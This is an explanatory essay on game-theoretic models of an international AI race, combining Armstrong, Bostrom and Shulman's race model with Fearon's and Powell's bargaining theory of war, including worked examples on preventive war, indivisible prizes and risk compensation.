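# The bargaining theory of war in formal models of the AI race

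## The race model and the war model before they were combined

The bargaining theory of war, from international relations, treats fighting as a failed negotiation. Because war destroys lives and wealth, two states that could roughly foresee how a war between them would end would both do better to agree to those terms at the start. The theory is about what prevents them from doing so. Models of the AI race, a younger and smaller literature, describe rivals who each want to be first to build a very powerful AI and can get there sooner by taking less care over safety. The two literatures developed separately until after 2020, when researchers began to combine them in models where states race for advanced AI and may also fight over it.

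Both models rest on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states that choose whether to race or pause, describes such outcomes as stable. A stable outcome can still leave every player worse off than some other arrangement would.

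### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

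The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, s. The AI works with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that harms everyone, including the losers. In the example just given, the weaker and more careless team wins, and the world faces an 80% chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins the race. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams could prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they leave such cases out.

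The maximum capability µ determines how much capability matters relative to cutting precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, this helps only a little, and capability mostly decides the race. If they range only up to 0.5, a team can overcome any capability disadvantage by dropping precautions. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is one where no team takes any precautions.

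A team that reduces its safety slightly is more likely to win, but a disaster is also more likely if it wins. In equilibrium, each team chooses the level of safety at which these two effects balance, which depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking the win from an equally careful rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e when the AI is its own. But the cut also adds ε to the chance that the team's own AI causes a disaster, which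 matters in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain equals loss when s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. When safety is below full, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

When each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety is that capability divided by (en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Less capable teams take more risk, but never enough to overtake more capable ones, so the most capable team still wins.

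In the last case every team has full information, and only the two most capable teams matter. If the capability gap between them is Δ, the second team must set its safety Δ below the leader's to draw level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, where s is the leader's safety, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, that chance falls to 40%.

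The overall chance of disaster in each case is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows some values from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
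| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. The exception, shown in the last two rows, occurs when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The result that drew attention is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where people would be better off not knowing something true. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. At the highest enmity, knowing everyone's is never safer than knowing only one's own, but it can be when enmity and µ are both low, as in the fifth row. All of this assumes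 that the best performer wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*.

The teams in the paper's model can be either firms or states, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. The paper refers to "development teams" throughout, gives "people and organisations" as its example of developers unsure of their own capability, and recommends building trust "between nations and groups". Other early work was equally broad. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) wrote of competition between businesses, nations and regions. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, made the players two states.

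Whether the players are firms or states affects what they can do besides race. A government can punish a firm for wrecking a competitor's laboratory, but a state has no government above it and may have an army. The *AI race* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a race between governments could make conflict between great powers more likely. The model's payoffs do not include that danger.

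Nor could it, because a team in *Racing to the Precipice* makes exactly one decision, its level of safety. It cannot do any of the following:

- attack a rival, or sabotage its work;
- threaten to do so unless the rival slows down;
- pay a rival to stop, or offer it a share of the winnings;
- sign a binding agreement on safety;
- spend more to raise its own capability;
- respond in any way after losing.

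As policy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share technology, merge, or make agreements that move them away from a dangerous equilibrium. But players in the model cannot take these steps, which either change its inputs or fall outside it altogether. Bostrom had also considered violence. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's 2015 summary of a chapter from his book *Superintelligence*, lists less damage "from conflict over the race" among the benefits he expected from collaboration. In the same discussion, Miles Brundage thought the race model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. In particular, he doubted that safety and capability always trade off.

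The missing options matter most for the team that is behind. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. The laggard then gets 0 whether the leader's AI works or causes a disaster. A real state in that position would look hard for a way to stop the leader, but the laggard in the model can only cut its own safety and try to overtake.

### Why rational states fight

In the war model, states can attack whenever they like, and the question is why they ever do. Fearon (1995) began *Rationalist Explanations for War* by observing that wars are costly and yet keep happening. One explanation is that leaders are irrational, and another is that they enjoy the spoils while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask how two states could end up at war when each acts rationally as a single unit and counts the full cost.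 Powell (2006) later called this the inefficiency puzzle of war.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. It could be a stretch of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything, but A pays a cost cA and B pays a cost cB whatever the result. On average, then, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Neither will accept less than that in a negotiation:

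- A accepts any share x of at least p − cA.
- B accepts if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is at most p + cB.

Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war, though at each end of this interval one side is indifferent. The interval is called the bargaining range. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A needs at least 0.5 and B will let A have at most 0.7, so both sides prefer any split in between to fighting.

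The width of the range is cA + cB, here 0.2, and does not depend on p. If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9. So a military imbalance, however large, gives the weaker side a worse deal but is not by itself a reason for war.

Fearon measured the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so the same destruction leaves a narrower bargaining range when more is at stake. A war that destroys the equivalent of $10 billion on each side costs each of them 0.1 if the prize is worth $100 billion, and 0.01 if it is worth $1 trillion.

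Fearon used this range to show that several familiar explanations of war explain very little. One is that states fight when the expected benefits exceed the costs. In the example, both states meet that condition, since war is worth 0.5 to one and 0.3 to the other, yet both would rather split the prize 60 to 40. Another is that states fight because of anarchy, the absence of any authority above them. Anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why a state would choose a costly fight over a settlement worth more to it.

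Fearon stated three assumptions that the range depends on. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The states must not enjoy gambling for its own sake; if they dislike risk, the range gets wider. Finally, the prize must be divisible. A throne, for example, is hard to divide, and a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepted indivisibility as a logical possibility but doubted that it explains much, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots.

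Whether the prize can be divided is a harder question for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the winner of an AI race might gain so much that "bargaining over shares of a pie" is the wrong way to describe it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a rival that could guarantee to share the wealth from its AI would be offering something far better than war, but that the guarantee is hard to make. The second view seems stronger, because much of what advanced AI might produce is wealth, which is easy to divide. It is harder to be sure of receiving one's share later.

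That leaves two main answers to the puzzle. The first is private information, which is what a state knows about its own capability or resolve and its rival does not. In the example, suppose A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.25 and thinks the two equally likely. A could demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case. Or it could demand 0.85, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If they are low, B will fight, and A will get only its war value of 0.5. The higher demand is worth 0.675 on average, slightly more than 0.65, so a rational A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. Ignorance alone does not fully explain the war, though, since B could just tell A what its costs are. But B has every reason to claim low costs whether or not it has them, so A learns nothing from the claim. B can make itself more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising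 troops, but that may itself bring war closer. Private information about strength works in a similar way. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a boast about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

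The second answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even if the states understand each other perfectly. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, and war still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can expect 0.65 from attacking first, so it will keep the peace only for at least that share. B can expect 0.4 from attacking first, so it will leave A at most 0.6, and no division keeps both peaceful. A preemptive attack is one made in the belief that the other side is about to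 strike. Fearon thought that advantages this large were rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other problems worse. Commitment also fails when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Fearon also proved that a large enough expected shift in power can cause war through a commitment problem.

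Neither answer predicts particular wars well. *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke's 1999 reply to Fearon, argues that if uncertainty causes war, then explaining why one crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had conceded something close to this. States always have secrets and never have a world government, so these facts cannot explain why one dispute turns violent and the next does not. But he argued that one must first have the mechanism, and can then ask which conditions set it off, such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting.

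In an AI race the power shift could be very large. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others and keep doing so. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry sets the threshold at complete world domination. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

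A state with such a lead has a probability of winning a war, Fearon's p, that stays close to 1. If war would cost B 0.1 of the prize, the most A can demand without a fight is p + 0.1. Once p reaches 0.9, A can demand the entire prize, and a rational B hands it over. This suggests one way to interpret the enmity term, e, in the race model, where Armstrong and colleagues assume its value. A loser has an e of 1 if it expects the winner to take everything and regards that as no better than a disaster. How much a state fears losing the race then depends partly on what it expects the winner to demand afterwards. Fearon's one-period model cannot develop this idea further because it holds p fixed, so B never has to choose between fighting now, when p is 0.6, and bargaining later, when p is 0.9.

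## Shifting power as a reason to fight early

Fearon gave B that choice by letting the two states bargain repeatedly while the odds of winning a war change between rounds. They now dispute a stream of prizes, such as the yearly income from a province, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole stream from then on.

A two-period example shows how bargaining can fail. Suppose that a leader and a laggard in AI divide a prize worth 1 in each period. A state that is behind in AI need not be weaker in war, and if the two fought today, the laggard would win with probability 0.6. Before the second period, the leader will make a breakthrough that reduces this probability to 0.05. A war costs each side 0.1, once. In each period the leader proposes a division, and the laggard accepts it or fights. Both sides know all of this.

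In the second period, war would be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to the laggard, so the leader can demand the entire prize and the laggard will let it go. In the first period, the most the leader can offer for peace is that period's entire prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0 = 1 to the laggard. Fighting in the first period gives the laggard a 60% chance of both prizes, worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so it fights. If war cost it more than 0.2, it would accept the offer instead.

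War leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful split. It is worth 1.1 to the laggard and 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the leader, while splitting each prize 60 to 40 would give them 1.2 and 0.8. Even the whole first prize and a tenth of the second would be enough to keep the laggard at peace, and the leader would gladly promise that tenth. But the promise is worth nothing, because both sides can foresee that the laggard will have no way to enforce it when the second prize is divided.

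This laggard's enmity, e, is 1 because it expects to get nothing after the breakthrough. It would keep the peace if e were 0.9 or less.

Fearon argued that the laggard attacks because it dislikes the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects the leader to attack it later. He used the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Had Iraq gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain on much better terms. The laggard does not misjudge the leader's motives or strength, but it has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period unless it received a share, the leader would have to give it one. But by then fighting would be worse for the laggard than giving in, so its threat, like the leader's promise, is not credible.

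### Size, speed, time and cost

Fearon solved the same problem for states that expect to bargain forever. Let the leader's chance of winning be p1 now and p2 from the next period on, and let c be the laggard's cost of war. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a state values the next period's prize relative to this one's. The laggard attacks if δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)². For a very patient state, with δ close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero, because the laggard bears the cost of war only once and that cost is small compared with an endless stream of prizes. Almost any increase in the leader's power would then cause a war. This conclusion seems too strong.

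*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) assumes instead that war destroys a fraction d of all present and future prizes, and that the declining state makes the offers. Very patient states then fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the leader's chance of winning. The left side is what the laggard gains by fighting before the shift rather than after, and the right side is what the war destroys. In the example Δ is 0.55, so a patient laggard attacks if war would destroy less than about 35% of the prizes. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to cause one. Powell showed that a more general version of this condition, in which the shift within one period exceeds what the parties save by not fighting, also underlies existing models of coups and long civil wars.

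The size of the shift matters in the two-period example as well. With a war cost of 0.1, the laggard fights only if the breakthrough lowers its chance of winning below 0.2. Above 0.2, it could still extract enough in the second period to make waiting worthwhile.

With two periods, if the laggard's chance of winning today is only 0.5, war is worth 1 before its cost. That is no more than the peaceful offer, so the laggard never fights. Adding a third period, with the breakthrough still coming after the first, raises the value of war to 1.5 before its cost, but the leader can still offer little more than today's prize. The laggard now fights whenever war costs less than 0.5, although the military balance is the same. With a longer future, today's prize, the only one the leader can reliably hand over, is a smaller part of what is at stake. A laggard that cares little about the future is much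 less willing to fight. If the laggard in Powell's version starts with a 0.6 chance of winning and values each period half as much as the one before, it will fight only if war destroys less than 7% of the prizes.

The speed of the decline also affects whether the laggard attacks. If there are still three periods and a war cost of 0.1, but the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.275 and then to 0.05, war in the second period would be worth 0.275 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.45 to the laggard. The leader can concede that much. Peace in the first period is therefore worth up to 1.45 to the laggard, against 1.4 for war, so it does not attack. The total decline is the same as in the sudden case, but the laggard keeps enough power in the second period to obtain the concessions that make peace worthwhile.

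The two- and three-period figures assume that the leader sets the terms. If the laggard could set them in the second period of the original example, as it does in Powell's version, it could claim 0.15, since war would be worth only 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the leader. Peace would then be worth 1.15 to the laggard, so it would not fight. Powell noted that bargaining strength softens a state's decline in this way. But over three periods the same laggard would still fight, because war would be worth 1.7 to it and peace only 1.2.

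There is some experimental evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), volunteers played a two-stage game in which a rising power makes offers and a declining power accepts or fights. The declining players started fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller. The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Fearon quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have bound itself to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubted that this fear alone caused the war, and thought it made Germany more willing to take risks in a crisis that had other causes. Many rising powers have not been attacked. For example, Britain gave up influence in the Americas as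 the United States grew, and no country fought Japan over its economic boom in the 1980s.

One explanation for the peaceful cases is that a rising state can limit its own rise. Fearon observed that such a state may prefer giving away some of its new strength to being attacked. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves that shifts in power never cause war in a model where both sides know everything and can negotiate over the sources of their power. A leader in AI could in principle slow down to keep the laggard's chance of winning from falling below 0.2.

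Powell also described a reason to fight early that doesn't depend on a sudden shift in power. To keep the peace, each state must keep paying for enough arms to deter the other. If patient states together spend 15% of their resources on this, at least one of them prefers a war that would destroy less than 15%. In 1953, Eisenhower similarly thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. A long AI race with no breakthrough could put the same pressure on a laggard that has to spend heavily just to stay close.

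### The argument applied to superintelligence

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* (September 2025), Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Delaney argues that private information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence, and that commitment problems matter more.

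Delaney argues that a country that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons, or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Other countries can normally punish a treaty violation by cutting trade and military cooperation, but they could not punish this country, so its earlier promises would no longer bind it. Its rivals can foresee this, so they have a self-interested reason to go to war first. Delaney calls this a pre-emptive war, but in the terms used here it would be preventive, because it responds to a future loss of power rather than an imminent attack.

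The reasoning follows the two-period example closely, with superintelligence as the breakthrough. Whether war follows depends on the numbers, and Delaney gives only one, a chance above 50% that a state which builds superintelligence alone gains a decisive advantage. Powell's condition can show how much that figure matters. Suppose a patient laggard thinks the breakthrough might either cut its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.05, as before, or leave it unchanged. The table shows how destructive a war the laggard would be willing to start.

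| Laggard's belief that the breakthrough will be decisive | It attacks if war destroys less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% of the prizes |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 100% | 35% |

One reader of the essay put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, arguing that almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably defeat a nuclear deterrent. At that estimate, the laggard would fight only if war destroyed very little of what was at stake. Even at Delaney's 50%, it would not start a war that destroyed a quarter of everything at stake, and a large nuclear war would probably destroy more than that. The argument therefore gives a better reason for sabotage or cyberattacks than for open war between nuclear powers. Sabotage would destroy less, but the laggard would also gain less from it, because victory in the model is permanent and sabotage may only delay the leader for some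 months.

Nuclear weapons also reduce the danger by limiting the shift in power. Even a first strike that destroyed 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do enormous damage to the United States, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They add that fears of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. This is a fair reply, because the laggard in the model acts on the odds it expects, even if they are wrong.

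The laggard also has to see the breakthrough coming. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a follow-up from December 2025, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. Progress from automated AI research to superintelligence could be so fast that China would notice too late, or so slow that the United States would never get far ahead. Delaney expects something in between, lasting months to years, which would give China time to respond. In the model, this is the dangerous range because the shift is foreseeable but too fast for the leader to appease the laggard with concessions along the way. The shift could still be gradual if China copied or stole each American advance, or if the United States moved in steps so small that none seemed worth a fight. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, recounts that Delaney and Peter Wildeford had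 questioned whether one state could pull decisively ahead when the two countries were probably only months apart.

The step about promises is the strongest, because it is hard to think of anything a state could do beforehand that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Delaney does consider whether the United States could write into its AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it could show that it would not threaten other nations' survival. The assumption that the leader would use its advantage to take everything is weaker. Delaney notes that even a state sure of winning might find that subduing China was not worth it. In the two-period example, the laggard needs only a tenth of the second prize, so a fairly small amount of expected goodwill or indifference would prevent the war.

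More openness would not solve this problem, since the states in the example already know everything about each other. In the September essay, Delaney recommends transparency because it helps with private information, but concedes that learning more about a rival's AI could make a country more worried.

In the follow-up, Delaney estimates a 70% chance or so that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Given that belief, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60% as well. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that the attacks cause such a delay but the United States does not back down, the outcome that carries most of the danger of a wider war. These are one person's guesses,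 and they treat the steps as largely independent. A reader who worked through the same steps put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at 95% but the chance of direct strikes at only 20%, which fits the point about cost.

### Can states divide the prize?

Emery-Xu and colleagues object to describing an AI race as the division of a pie because of how suddenly power would shift and how large the prize would be. They cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

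A very large prize can still be divided, so its size alone does not determine whether the two sides fight. A larger prize may even make a deal easier, depending on whether the laggard could seize the leader's AI in a war or only wreck it. Suppose the breakthrough raises the second prize from 1 to 10, but a war at any time would destroy the technology and leave that prize at 1. War today is still worth 1.1 to the laggard, so after receiving the first prize it needs another 0.1, which is now only 1% of the second. If the winner of a war would instead capture the technology, war is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.1 = 6.5 to the laggard, and it needs more than half of the second prize.

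Bargaining theory still applies to the AI race when power shifts suddenly. Fearon and Powell expect bargaining to fail in that case. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Fearon on the danger that rivals will attack to stop a shift in power, before turning to the risk of accidents.

The objection is strongest if the prize is world domination, which two states cannot both have. But Fearon's suggestions of adding money to a deal or drawing lots have precedents. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts.

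Powell turned the idea of drawing lots into a proof. Suppose one state would win a war with probability 0.6, the prize cannot be divided, and fighting would destroy a tenth of it. War is worth 0.54 to that state and 0.36 to the other. A lottery with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.6 and 0.4, and both should prefer it. The obstacle is that the loser may refuse to accept the result and fight anyway. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if neither can go to court afterwards. He concluded that an indivisible prize is another commitment problem rather than the separate cause of war that Fearon had allowed it to be.

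This answers most of the objection. If only one state has a decisive strategic advantage, the other keeps its share of the income from AI only as long as the first allows. When nobody can enforce a division after the race, the payoffs Emery-Xu and colleagues use, 1 for a successful winner and 1 − e for the loser, are a reasonable description of the outcome. They fit the period before the breakthrough much less well, because the laggard still has military power to bargain with. However, the laggard in the bargaining example can only accept the breakthrough or fight to prevent it, and cannot try to reach it first.

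## The laggard that gambles on unsafe technology

A laggard that tries to reach the breakthrough first may have to deploy technology it does not yet understand. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that face this choice. They first presented the work in 2021 and still labelled their November 2022 draft preliminary.

The two states compete for a technology that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of each period, both states choose whether to wait or deploy. At the end, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state at level 1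 has only one version, which is weak and at the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can deploy without risk and wins if it gets the chance to deploy.

If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first, and a coin toss settles the order if the versions are equally strong. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, the race continues.

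Deployment covers how a state uses a technology as well as what it builds. Eisenhower, for example, let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made a fast response more certain, but he knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each. Enmity, e, is always below 1, so losing the race is never as bad as a disaster. When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest total risk (the chance that the race ever ends in disaster), so their figures are best cases.

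### How a safer technology can raise the risk

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. In the paper's example, each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more, and the leader's weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The table shows what happens as each state's strongest version (the laggard has only one) becomes more dangerous. The total risks follow from the paper's settings.

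| Disaster risk of a strongest version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Strongest | Deploys | Strongest | 5% |
| 10% | Strongest | Deploys | Strongest | 11% |
| Just under 17% | Strongest | Deploys | Strongest | 18% |
| 17% to 20% | Weaker | Waits | Strongest | 9–10% |
| Above 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker | 4% |

Above about 20%, even tied states prefer the weaker version. The leader can therefore wait, because the laggard catching up would not lead to a reckless contest. Between about 17% and 20%, tied states would use their strongest versions, so the leader deploys its weaker one, hoping to win before the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, the laggard is also willing to deploy, and the leader responds with its strongest version.

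A safety improvement that cuts the risk of the strongest versions from 21% to 16% therefore raises the total risk from 4% to about 17%. In this example, if the risk of the strongest versions starts above 20%, no such improvement lowers the total risk. Even if the strongest versions become as safe as the leader's weaker one, at 5%, the total risk is slightly higher than it was when everyone held back.

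Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous but safety work more useful, because states that are already reckless have less caution to lose when the technology becomes safer. At e = 0.6, the states deploy their strongest versions until the risk of doing so reaches about 30%, and the total risk peaks near 33%. The total risk then falls to about 8% once the strongest versions are dangerous enough to deter even tied states. An improvement that brings the strongest versions' own risk below roughly 7.5% would make the total risk lower still.

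Economists call this effect risk compensation: people use equipment more dangerously when it is safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, an EA Forum post, shows that it can occur without a race. In its model, a single AI lab chooses a capability level C, and the AI is safe with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The lab values a safe outcome at C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k. If k is 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 makes the lab triple C from 1 to 3, and the probability that the AI is safe falls from 61% to 47%. If k is 0, that probability stays at 37% whatever the value of S.

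It is less certain whether risk compensation can cancel the whole benefit or even increase risk overall. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model of competing companies, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe helped to build. It treats a net increase in risk as an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice and depends on restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and how the winner of the race is determined. The sudden jumps in *Safety Not Guaranteed* are also partly due to the small number of versions a state can choose from. With a continuous range, the state would probably become bolder gradually.

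Risk compensation also requires some initial restraint. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argued that AI developers currently aren't holding back much, so safety work has little caution to erode. The post's author largely agreed, but thought that this could change once systems became both more valuable and more dangerous. The table is consistent with the reader's argument, because total risk falls steadily with better safety as long as the states are already deploying everything they have.

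The kind of safety work also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own speed. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. When that chance is low, the firms race, much as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But faster safety research makes them more willing to slow down, because a firm then gives up less growth by staying within the safe limit.

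This effect can be large when the hazard is constant. Suppose the parameters are those in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard rate of 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firms race, because lasting restraint requires a hazard rate of at least 0.5. If it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, lasting restraint is possible at hazard rates of 0.1 or more, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium above 0.2. Speeding up safety research can therefore discourage a race, but making existing systems less dangerous can encourage one.

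A more pessimistic model suggests that danger would not deter anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe harms a state equally whether it or its rival causes it, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy. This follows if the rival is going to deploy anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, neither condition has to hold, because a state that waits can learn to deploy more safely and its rival may wait too.

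### When the laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues found that a race can be most dangerous when one state is behind but could still win, rather than when the states are level. They compare the laggard to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

Let L be the chance that one attempt to deploy the level-1 version settles the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If two tied states both wait, each loses half the time, so waiting is worth −e/2. Deploying the level-1 version removes that expected loss in a fraction L of cases but adds a risk of disaster, δ1. It is therefore worthwhile if eL/2 is greater than δ1.

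A laggard expects to lose almost every time if progress is slow and the leader is already deploying. Its payoff from waiting is close to −e, so it has about twice as much to gain from ending the race early. But the same version is more dangerous when the laggard deploys it, with a disaster risk of δ0 instead of δ1. The laggard gambles if eL exceeds a threshold τ, which is close to δ0 when progress is slow.

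Proposition 2 in the paper divides races into three regions:

- If eL is at most 2δ1, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk in either state of the race.
- If eL is between 2δ1 and τ, the laggard waits, and a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If eL is above τ, the laggard gambles, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

The proposition holds when the weaker version is safe enough for states at level 2, the strongest versions are moderately dangerous, and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough. The paper's numerical calculations suggest that the main pattern also holds well beyond these conditions.

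In another of the paper's examples, δ0 is 11%, δ1 is 1%, and each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. If L is 14%, the total risks are as follows.

| Enmity e | eL | Laggard behind the leader | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 41% | 7% |

The laggard starts to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.8. At 0.5, a tied race is riskier than one with a laggard, but only by about 0.03 percentage points. At 0.9, a race with a laggard is six times as dangerous as a tied one. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a disaster risk of 1% per attempt instead of 11%.

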